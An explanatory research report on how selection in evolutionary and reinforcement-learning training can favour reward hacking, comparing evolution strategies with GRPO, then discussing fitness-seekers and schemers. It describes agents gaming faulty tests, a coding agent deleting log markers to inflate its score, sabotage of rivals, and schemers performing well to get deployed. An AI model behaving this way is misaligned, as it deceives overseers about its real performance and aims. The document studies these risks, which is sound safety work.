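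A different remedy is to limit how long a policy can stay. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) evolved designs for neural networks in a population of 100. In each cycle, the program drew 25 models at random, altered the design of the most accurate one and trained the new design. It then discarded the oldest model instead of the worst. A model that scored well by luck is therefore eventually discarded, and its design persists only if its descendants also train well. However, the program returned the most accurate model from the whole run, including discarded ones, so luck could still affect the final choice. The researchers retrained the best 20 designs from each run at a larger size, which gives some protection against this.

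### Population-based training

In population-based training (PBT), selection acts on learners that are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used it to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's weights. In their reinforcement learning experiments, 10 to 80 agents repeated four steps:

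1. Each agent trains with its own weights and settings for one to ten million steps.
2. The program averages the agent's reward over its last ten episodes.
3. An agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random agent in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

(An alternative version of step 3 compares an agent with one random rival and copies the rival only if a statistical test shows that it did better.)

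On a set of 3D games, the method reached an average of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when the same number of agents were trained on random settings. Some of the gain came from copying weights, which let agents that had been lucky in their exploration spread through the population.

The copying step can use a different measure from the training step. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators, they chose which ones to copy by one classifier's rating of the images and reported another classifier's rating, to avoid overfitting the reported measure. The rating used for selection rose from 6.39 for the best baseline to 6.80, and the reported rating rose slightly more, from 6.45 to 6.89. Both ratings came from image classifiers, though, and could share the same errors.

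Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT as greedy. An agent that trails at one check can lose its weights even if it would later have overtaken the others, as happens to the slow starter under truncation. The learning rate is the usual example. Lowering it improves performance at once, but a network whose rate drops too early can no longer move far from its current solution. Agents with lower rates score higher at the next check, others copy them, and the rates fall again.

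*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) tries to correct this by selecting partly on progress. It divides the agents into groups, one of which competes on current performance, as before. For an agent in another group, a separate worker copies its weights and trains the copy with the next group's settings. The agent's score depends on how quickly the copy improves. The method assumes that when two networks perform equally well under similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

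They tested the method on ImageNet, a large image classification task, with 50 workers per run. They then trained new networks using the learning-rate schedules each run found. Ordinary PBT's schedules gave 71.7% test accuracy, and the new method's gave 76.5%, about the same as a hand-tuned schedule (76.6%).

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, kept current reward as the score but varied how often they applied selection. They divided 32 agents into four groups, which go through selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. When an agent from a slower group outperforms a mediocre agent in a faster one, the mediocre agent copies the better agent's weights and settings. Agents in slower groups copy only weights from faster ones, so they can't pick up a learning rate that fell too early.

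The table shows the best agent's reward on five simulated robots, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Robot | PBT, 50 million steps | PBT, 1 billion | Random settings, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
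| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

After a billion steps, PBT performed worse than random settings on four of the five robots. On Walker2D, it had gained almost nothing since the first 50 million steps. Poor settings were only part of the cause. When Doulazmi and colleagues, in a further experiment, gave every agent the same fixed settings and let PBT copy only weights, it still sometimes fell behind agents that trained independently, because repeated copying had made the population too uniform.

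Greedy selection lowers the reward the evaluator measures, so a designer can detect it by comparing population-based training (PBT) with random settings. That comparison can't reveal an exploit. One of the traps on Humanoid is running on one leg, which the agents abandon only if another way of moving eventually earns more. If the exploit has the highest long-run reward, a less greedy rule could make the population more likely to end with it.

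### Archives

A low-scoring policy that could lead to better ones is more likely to survive if it doesn't have to compete with the whole population. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring policy found for each. The program picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its policy, and records the variant's score and behaviour. The variant enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its current policy scores lower. Researchers use the term quality diversity for methods like this, which look for many different good policies instead of one.

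Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites for their six-legged robot and sorted policies into cells by how long each foot touched the ground. Five levels of contact time for each foot gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Because MAP-Elites keeps the best policy in each cell, the policy that made the robot walk on its elbows had to outscore only other policies that kept all six feet off the ground.

An exploit that depends on a particular behaviour stays in the cells for that behaviour. If Cheney and colleagues had sorted their soft robots by body size, the tiny vibrating ones would have taken over the smallest size classes, but larger robots would have kept theirs. Other exploits work in any cell. Node 114's removal of the log markers would raise the score of almost any coding agent in that experiment, however it did its tasks. Descendants with different habits could spread the change to other cells until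 most of the archive had it. Each cell can also acquire its own exploit.

The winner's curse applies within each cell too. In the earlier example with normal errors, spreading 1,000 variants evenly over 100 cells would give 100 winners with an average gap of 1.1 between score and true value, instead of one winner with a gap of 2.3. But a designer who deploys the archive's top scorer gets the same policy as one who picked the highest-scoring variant of the 1,000 without using cells.

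### Choosing parents by their descendants

Systems that evolve coding agents keep possible parents in an archive. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. A low-scoring agent can therefore still be selected, but the rule assumes that agents that code well also make good parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies this assumption as a limitation, because continued improvement depends on better coders also being better at modifying agents.

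In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, after each search, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) correlated the number used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, which both use the agent's own score to choose parents.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The estimate for agent a is

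$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade of }a}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade of }a}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes six of ten tasks and its two children pass three and four. Agent B passes only four of ten, but its children pass seven and six. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has passed 13 of 30 tasks and B's has passed 17, so B is more likely to be the next parent. The program draws a plausible success rate for each agent, given its clade's record, and chooses the agent with the highest draw, so agents with short records can be chosen even when their estimates aren't the highest.

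The pooled measure's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on one set of coding tasks and 0.63 on another when each agent was weighted by the number of evaluations behind its estimate. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its result could not inflate the correlation. Without the weighting, the measure's advantage over the other two systems was much smaller on the first set (0.51 compared with 0.41 and 0.44) and larger on the second (0.87 compared with 0.36 and 0.27).

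After 800 evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3%). Chance could easily produce a difference of two tasks. A longer run is better evidence that selection improved the agents' general coding ability. Its best agent raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4% on the 500 tasks used for selection, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks outside that set.

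Pooling reduces the effect of luck, because children don't inherit a lucky score. But it could make an exploit spread faster. If node 114's descendants kept its altered marker code, their perfect scores would add to its record and make it more likely to be chosen as a parent again.

### Traits that persist without a score

Some traits spread or persist even though the evaluator doesn't score them and the selection rule doesn't refer to them. The causes include hitchhiking, the way programs vary, the effects of mutation, and chance.

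Evolving programs tend to grow longer without working better, which researchers call bloat. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail of food, with and without selection on the score, and showed that selection caused the growth. They argue that once improvements become rare, most surviving variants only match their parents' scores, and more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. For example, a program of five instructions has one version with no idle instructions, six with one, and 252 with five. They also argue that this growth is inherent in combining a fixed evaluator with programs of variable length. A neural network with a fixed number of weights can't grow this way.

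Under score-proportional selection, a policy that tolerates mutation can beat one with a higher score. Suppose controller A scores 10, but 60% of its mutated copies fail and leave no descendants. Controller B scores 7, and only 20% of its mutated copies fail. If every copy mutates, A's effective score is 4 and B's is 5.6, so B wins. If only one copy in ten mutates, A wins by 9.4 to 6.9.

Wilke and colleagues (2001) observed this reversal in digital organisms, and named it "survival of the flattest". They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times as high in one member of each pair. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these types compete, the slower copier won in all 12 cases once the mutation rate was high enough. (Evolution strategies have a related tendency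 to favour flat regions.)

When offspring are mutated copies of their parents, selection favors policies that still score well after mutation. An exploit that mutation easily breaks can therefore lose to a more robust policy that does the intended task, while a simple exploit, such as falling over, may survive mutations that would ruin a gait. Elitism weakens this selection for robustness because it copies the top scorer without mutation.

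Drift is a change in a population's make-up through chance alone. Suppose half of a population of 100 lander controllers steer for the pad and half for the centre of the map, and both kinds always earn the same score. If each generation consists of 100 random draws from the last, one kind will disappear after about 139 generations on average, and each is equally likely to survive. Asoh and Mühlenbein (1994), in *On the Mean Convergence Time of Evolutionary Algorithms without Selection and Mutation*, derived such times mathematically and checked them with simulations. The time is almost proportional to population size, so a larger population delays the loss but does not make the intended goal any more likely to survive.

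Selection on other traits speeds up drift because it reduces the number of parents. If only the top 20 controllers reproduce, and their scores are unrelated to where they steer, one kind disappears after about 28 generations. If the scores are heritable, selection tends to keep or remove whole families of controllers together, so one kind disappears even sooner.

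## Whether evolution strategies exploit a reward less than reinforcement learning

Most of the selection rules in the previous section copy whole policies, so a policy that has found an exploit passes it on intact. Evolution strategies (ES) instead keep one central policy, score many slightly altered copies of it, move its parameters towards those of the copies that scored well, and discard the copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters and concluded that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They support this with an argument about the parameters near an exploit and with one experiment.

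### The update

Call the model's parameters θ. In each iteration, the program makes N copies and adds random noise to every parameter, so that copy i has parameters θ + σε_i. Here σ sets the size of the noise, and ε_i is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The program scores every copy and converts the scores to z-scores, Z_i, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The new central policy is

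$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where α sets the length of the step. Suppose three copies change one weight by +σ, 0 and −σ, and score 5, 3 and 1. Their z-scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the average of Z times ε is 0.82, and the weight rises by 0.82α. The program then discards all three copies.

This limits how far a single lucky or cheating copy can move the centre. In a group of 30, the size Qiu and colleagues mostly used, no z-score can exceed √29, or about 5.4, however high the copy's raw score. They usually set α to half of σ, so one extreme copy pulls the centre at most 9% of the way towards itself. Under truncation, the same copy would have passed on all its parameters.

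### Climbing an average

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, state that the evolution strategies update adjusts the parameters θ to increase the average of F over random perturbations of θ, where F(θ) is the expected reward at θ.

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathrm{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

To find its slope, write the average as an integral over the perturbed parameters u, weighted by a normal density centred on θ. Only the density depends on θ, and its derivative is the density multiplied by (u − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope is therefore

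$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathrm{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The average of score times perturbation over the N copies estimates this expression. Converting scores to z-scores mainly changes the step size. If a policy scores well but its neighbours score badly, its F_σ is low, and ES tends to move away from it.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that a policy that hacks the reward usually has few good policies around it. If so, averaging penalises exploits more than honest solutions, and ES should find fewer of them. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Joel Lehman and others trained a network with nearly 167,000 weights both with ES and with a method that estimates the slope at a single point. The ES networks were more robust to random changes in their weights. This supports the claim that ES prefers broad regions, but it doesn't show that exploits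 lie in narrow ones.

### How narrow an exploit has to be

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, perturbed by noise with standard deviation 1. An exploit earns a reward of 10 within an interval and nothing outside it, while an honest solution earns 1 across a region much broader than the noise. If the interval is 0.1 wide, a perturbed copy of a policy at its centre lands inside only 4% of the time, so the exploit averages 0.4, less than the honest solution. If the interval is 2 wide, copies land inside 68% of the time and the exploit averages 6.8, far more than the honest solution. The two average the same reward when the interval is about 0.25 wide, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

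With more parameters, an exploit can be narrow in several directions at once. An exploit that is 2 wide in each of six directions averages 1.0, about the same as the honest solution, and one that is 2 wide in each of ten directions averages 0.2. Averaging should therefore work best against exploits that need many weights to take precise values, but it also penalises honest skills that need the same precision.

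Some exploits are broad. Sims's falling creatures scored more the taller they grew, so small changes in height barely affected their reward. A language model that has learned to stop after one meaningless symbol may also tolerate noise well, perhaps better than a model that has to work out an answer before it stops. In such cases smoothing would favour the exploit, because ES averages the score rather than the true value. Qiu and colleagues offer their smoothing hypothesis as a plausible explanation of their results, but concede that they have no direct evidence for it.

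They also suggest a second mechanism, based on how each method finds exploits. Their main comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the tokens (pieces of text) in the better answers more likely. Because it samples every token at random, GRPO occasionally picks a very unlikely one and can then reinforce it. ES adds random noise to the model's weights instead. Qiu and colleagues had every perturbed copy of the model choose its most likely token at each step, so a copy could produce an odd symbol only if the noise made that symbol the most likely token.

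The difference in exposure could be large. With 30 answers to each of two prompts over 1,000 iterations, GRPO samples 60,000 answers. If one answer in 10,000 were a short string of nonsense, GRPO would sample about six even before reinforcing any. ES could generate as many answers without producing one. It might then avoid the exploit because it never produced it, whether or not the exploit was narrow.

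Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers than ES does. After they trained three models on school mathematics with GRPO, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts was lower than the original model's in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES raised that chance on average, although GRPO improved accuracy on single attempts more. A method that narrows a model's answers around early successes could settle on an exploit sooner once one appears, but they were measuring reasoning and did not test this.

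### Rewarding a model for short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer briefly. The reward depended only on the length of the answer.

$$R=-\,\big|\,\text{length of the answer}-\text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,\big|$$

Training used only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The shortest correct answers were "8" and "No", but any single character earned full reward on the first prompt, as did any two characters on the second. The test used eight other prompts, such as ones asking for the capital of France or the number of days in a week. Each setting was run four times for 1,000 iterations, with 30 perturbed copies of the model for ES and 30 sampled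 answers per prompt for GRPO.

Besides the reward, Qiu and colleagues measured each model's KL divergence from the original, as Gao and colleagues did for their overoptimization curves. For one prompt x, with π for the fine-tuned model and π₀ for the original, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the original model gives a particular short, correct answer half the time. A fine-tuned model that always gives that answer has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. One that always produces a symbol the original would produce once in a million answers has a divergence of 13.8. Designers often subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward that GRPO maximises, which penalises a model much more for nonsense than for brief, sensible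 answers.

The table gives results on the test prompts, with standard deviations across runs. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters.

| Method | KL penalty β | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
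| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies showed no reward hacking even without a penalty, and in most comparisons they reached similar rewards with lower divergence. Their rewards also varied much less between runs.

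Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these averages and do not report how many there were. Leaving them out probably explains why the table oddly shows GRPO diverging least without a penalty. The eight clean runs across the two ES settings are encouraging but few. Even if ES hacked the reward in 31% of runs, all eight would be clean about 5% of the time.

The choice of reward matters more than the number of runs. A nonsense string of the right length gets the same reward as the correct answer, so the exploit has no advantage. The argument about spikes and hills concerns exploits that score higher than the intended behaviour, as AdaEvolve's one-transaction schedule did. Here ES only had to avoid drifting from sensible short answers, which the original model could already give, into equally rewarded nonsense. The result is evidence that ES did so on one simple task, but it doesn't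 show what ES does when an exploit scores higher.

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, also covers arithmetic puzzles, mathematics benchmarks and Sudoku, but its evidence on reward hacking still comes only from the conciseness task. Qiu and colleagues repeat the claim of "less tendency to reward hacking" on their ICML 2026 poster, where they also list forgetting as a problem for future work. In the paper, they also suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, but neither the conciseness reward nor the eight test prompts measured this.

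### Forgetting what the reward leaves out

A policy can lose true value without exploiting the reward, if training damages abilities that the reward does not measure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, looked for such damage in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 200 examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. During training, they tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion.

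ES was close to its best Countdown result after about 200 iterations. Its accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling after that, ending about 10% below its best, while GRPO's accuracy stayed steady. By iteration 500, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues blame the forgetting on these large, widely spread changes, but they tested only one model, one training task and one ability the model had before training.

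Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out where the distance comes from. Most directions in a large model's parameter space hardly affect the reward. Along those directions the z-scores have nothing to do with the perturbations, so each update adds random noise with variance α²/N to every weight. Over T iterations and d parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is

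$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

Hoy and colleagues used ES to train a model with about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, for 100 iterations each, with a population of N = 30 and α = 0.00075. The formula predicts that the weights will be a distance of 87 from their starting point after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights 1.0 and 1.8. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore random drift. Quadrupling the population would halve the distance.

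Smoothing does not protect abilities that the training reward does not measure. It favours regions where that reward stays high under noise, but an unmeasured ability may be fragile in the directions where ES can change the parameters without lowering the reward.

The damage in Hoy and colleagues' experiment was moderate, and each method scored lower on one of two tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy after training on the four tasks fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. But when Hoy and colleagues ran ES for 300 iterations per task, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

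### Why the studies may disagree

Qiu and colleagues found that ES keeps the model close to the original, while later comparisons found that it moves the model very far away. Both findings can be true, because Qiu and colleagues measured behaviour on a few prompts and the later comparisons measured weights and unrelated abilities. Hoy and colleagues' results after the Countdown stage show both patterns. The table gives the median KL divergence over three runs.

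| Tested on | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (the trained task) | 0.200 | 0.381 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.135 | 0.051 |

On the task it was training for, ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did, in agreement with Qiu and colleagues. On the other three it changed behaviour more, by a factor of eleven in chemistry. The test prompts in the conciseness experiment were all short questions much like the training prompts, so they could easily have missed changes elsewhere. For the first ES setting in that experiment, the random-walk formula predicts a distance of about 240, further than anything Hoy and colleagues measured. (The true distance was probably somewhat smaller, since Qiu and colleagues found more small changes there than a random walk would produce.)

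Distance alone may not cause forgetting, however. When Ba and colleagues kept only the larger changes that ES had made to a model's weights, the model still performed well on the trained task, which suggests that the many small changes have little effect. Models also retained their other abilities well when Ba and colleagues chose suitable training settings. They think Abdi and colleagues' model forgot because it overfitted a small training set. But overfitting doesn't obviously explain the loss on MMLU. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, yet they report no overfitting when they trained on each task separately.

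Work on smaller networks may reconcile these findings. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and genetic algorithms with reinforcement learning on control problems that change over time. It examined the regions of weight space where perturbed policies still solve a task. The more these regions overlapped between successive tasks, the better a method tended to balance learning the new task against remembering the old one. On that account, forgetting depends less on how far training moves the weights than on whether they stay in the region that solves the old task.

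The GRPO baselines differ too. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues report 31.0% accuracy for their best version of GRPO and 37.3% for ES. Abdi and colleagues report 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for ES. Their accuracies are peaks on validation examples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but GRPO's accuracy clearly depends heavily on its implementation and settings. How often it hacks a reward may depend on them too. In the conciseness task, GRPO hacked the reward at the highest of the four learning rates that Qiu and colleagues tried, which was also the only one at which it reached the top rewards.

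### An experiment that could decide

A decisive comparison would need a reward with a known exploit that pays more than the intended behaviour, and a separate measure of true value that neither method trains on. Both methods would have to reach similar true value before the exploit appeared, so that ES could not look safe just because it had learned less. The comparison should run GRPO with and without a KL penalty and report every run, including the hacked ones. Ruling out a hacking rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without hacking.

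Two variations would separate the proposed mechanisms. In the first, the perturbed copies in ES would sample their answers at random, as GRPO does, instead of always choosing the most likely token. If hacking then appeared, ES had avoided it mainly because it hadn't found the exploit. In the second, ES would start from a model that GRPO had already taught to cheat, so it wouldn't need to find the exploit. If smoothing works as Qiu and colleagues propose, ES should stop using a narrow exploit and return to honest answers, but keep using a broad one.

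Researchers could also measure the width of an exploit directly. They could make a few hundred copies of a hacked model, perturb them with the same noise that ES uses, and compare their average reward with that of equally noisy copies of an honest model. If the hacked copies averaged well below the honest ones, the exploit would be narrow in the sense the argument requires. This test needs no new training, only the saved weights of the GRPO models that answered in nonsense symbols.

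## What selection on behaviour implies about a policy's motives

In the conciseness experiment, a model could earn full reward with the answer "8" or with a meaningless symbol. Two models that both answer "8" can also differ in motive, since one may be trying to answer the question and the other to earn the reward. They get the same score but could behave quite differently once the scoring stops.

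A motive here means an outcome that a policy chooses its actions to bring about, so the policy would choose a different action if it expected that one to bring about the outcome instead. The 59-line lander program has no motives in this sense, because it compares speed and tilt with fixed limits and predicts nothing. Language models can predict the results of their actions, so it makes sense to ask what motives they have.

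### From high scores to a motive

An informal argument leads from selection to motive:

1. Training keeps policies that score well.
2. A policy that aims at scoring well scores well.
3. So training tends to produce policies that aim at scoring well.

Selection tends to keep policies that score well, although luck and drift weaken this tendency. A policy that aims to score well also tends to do so, provided it knows what the evaluator rewards and can deliver it. But it doesn't follow that the policies selection keeps have that aim, because policies with other aims may score just as well.

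Suppose an evaluator scores coding agents on 100 tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject every correct program. The population contains equal shares of four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What it does about the faulty tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Writes the program the task asks for, and fails | 95 |
| Score-seeking | Works out what the tests accept, to raise its score | 100 |
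| Scheming | Does the same, so that it will be in use later and can pursue another aim | 100 |
| Habit-driven | Applies special cases it has picked up for these five tasks | 100 |

If each agent leaves exact copies in proportion to its score, the obedient agents fall from 25% of a large population to 2.5% after fifty generations, and each of the other three kinds rises to 32.5%. In a small population, random drift would eventually leave only one of those three, and the scores would not affect which one.

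The Price equation gives the same result. Among agents that all score 100, the number of copies doesn't vary with motive, so the covariance between the two is zero.

A flawed evaluator selects against the motive the designer wanted, because every exploit it allows gives an advantage to agents willing to use it. But the agents that replace the obedient ones don't necessarily care about their scores.

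### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which treats the link between selection and motives as a question of cause and effect. It describes a policy in terms of "cognitive patterns", the parts of its processing that influence its actions. Those actions can lead training to keep the pattern, which then influences behaviour in deployment. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to influence deployment behaviour are those whose actions do most to bring that influence about.

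For evolutionary training, the chain of consequences looks roughly like this:

$$\text{action}\rightarrow\text{test results}\rightarrow\text{score}\rightarrow\text{copies}\rightarrow\text{deployment}\rightarrow\text{later consequences}$$

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay that develops the model, describes three groups of motives that could each produce the fittest behaviour. The groups differ in how far along the chain their aims lie.

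A fitness-seeker values being selected, or something that leads directly to selection, such as the score, for its own sake. A schemer seeks selection as a means to something beyond deployment, usually a long-term goal that needs power or resources. A "kludge" is a mixture of context-specific drives toward things that lead to selection less directly, such as flattering the user or inserting the answer that a faulty test expects. None of these drives needs to refer to selection, as long as the mixture happens to suit the training cases.

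Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they aim for, because the policy with the highest average score isn't always the one copied most. Suppose truncation keeps every policy that scores above 7. A policy that reliably scores 8 always survives, while one that scores 5 or 15 with equal probability averages 10 but survives only half the time. A policy aiming for the highest expected score would take the gamble, but one aiming to be kept would choose the reliable 8. Under score-proportional selection, the gamble produces more copies on average, so both aims lead to the same choice. Redwood Research finds a similar effect in PPO, which limits how far one update can change an action's probability. Beyond that limit, extra reward brings no extra reinforcement.

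Rivals' scores also affect how many copies a policy gets. Under score-proportional selection, a policy that scores 4 against a single rival's 6 can expect 40% of the copies. If it sabotages the rival and cuts the rival's score to 2, it can expect 67% with the same score of its own. The essay lists policies that seek a high reward relative to others as another kind of fitness-seeker, and points out that GRPO would reinforce such sabotage because it compares each answer with the rest of its group.

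The range of outcomes a reward-seeker cares about depends on which actions share a reward. The essay calls the set of actions that share one an episode. Ten lander flights averaged into a single score are therefore one episode, and a controller that cared about that score would accept a crash on one flight if this somehow gained more on the other nine than the crash lost. In reinforcement learning, each action can have its own return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

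$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A policy might care only about the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so this policy behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. Evolutionary training scores only the whole policy, so it gives no separate advantage to caring about single actions.

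### What decides between equally fit motives

If several motives produce equally fit behaviour, something other than the score determines which one a policy ends up with. Redwood Research calls these other influences "implicit priors". The most basic is how often each motive arises before selection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variants seek a high score and all achieve it. The other 990 have various mixtures of habits, and 5% of them score equally well. Keeping only the top scorers raises the share of score-seekers from 1% to 17%, so most of the survivors still have mixtures of habits.

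Simplicity could favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A single aim that applies in every context can help, and so be reinforced, on every task, while a habit that fits one kind of test helps only on that kind. This difference matters more when the training tasks are varied, because a list of special cases works far better on 100 fixed tasks than on a continual supply of new ones.

A different consideration counts against schemers, which need extra reasoning along the lines of "score well for now, because this serves the long-term goal, and stop when it no longer does". If scoring well is always the best strategy during training, the condition for stopping never affects behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that it might then atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker.

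Random mutation can destroy reasoning that a policy doesn't use, because selection doesn't remove the variants in which it has broken. If each round of copying has a 1% chance of breaking the unused reasoning, it will still work in 37% of lineages after 100 generations and in 5% after 300. This calculation wouldn't apply if a language model rewrote the parent's code, because the model might keep unused reasoning that looks important or delete it if it looks pointless.

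The atrophy argument is weaker if designers run further checks before deployment. A policy that anticipates those checks benefits from planning further ahead, which helps both schemers and "influence-seekers", fitness-seekers that aim to be the policy in use. Redwood Research thinks influence-seekers could begin as schemers that have lost their original reason for wanting to be selected.

None of this makes fitness-seeking the expected result, and according to the essay it is far from certain to arise. The essay mentions "inoculation prompting", where the training prompt tells the model to exploit the flaw, as one way to help the intended motive compete. An obedient agent in the coding example would then also score 100, so selection would no longer remove it.

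Selection in some evolutionary systems hardly changes a model's motives. *Darwin Gödel Machine* froze the language model's weights, so selection could change only the code and instructions around it. Whatever motives the model had came from its earlier training, although new instructions could still affect which of them influenced its actions.

A clarification published in 2026 describes the limits of the behavioral selection model. The most important is that the model leaves out reflection. An AI system that can think about its own aims may revise them, and this could turn out to be the main cause of its motives. The clarification compares this with human motives, which owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection. Once AI systems can remember more and communicate with other copies of themselves, their motives might change during deployment in a similar way. The model also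 omits more specific ways a motive can arise, and it assumes for simplicity that one best behaviour exists.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why a policy might stop seeking fitness after reflecting on its goals. First, "reward" means little in situations far from training, so a policy that aims at it would have to decide what to aim at there. Second, if a policy mainly aims at reward on the current task but also has a weak long-term goal, only the long-term goal gives it a reason to influence its later goals.

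### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* attacks the inference more directly. Turner argues that reward is a cause of changes in a policy, and that it takes a separate argument to show that the policy will come to want it. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In their simplest form, the update after action a in situation s is

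$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the change in the parameters θ that would make the action more likely, and the return G_t scales that change. Nothing in the formula gives the policy information about reward or a desire for more of it.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, after which a person presses a button that delivers reward. The robot recognises rubbish, reaches for it and steers towards the bin, so the update strengthens the computations behind those actions. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will still never have acted in order to get the button pressed, so training will not have strengthened any tendency to do so. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to clear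 less rubbish. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons, even when they expect to enjoy them.

The essay also rejects the principle that selecting for something produces agents that want it. If the robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Many things coincide with reward in this way, and selection alone gives no reason to think the agent wants reward rather than one of the others.

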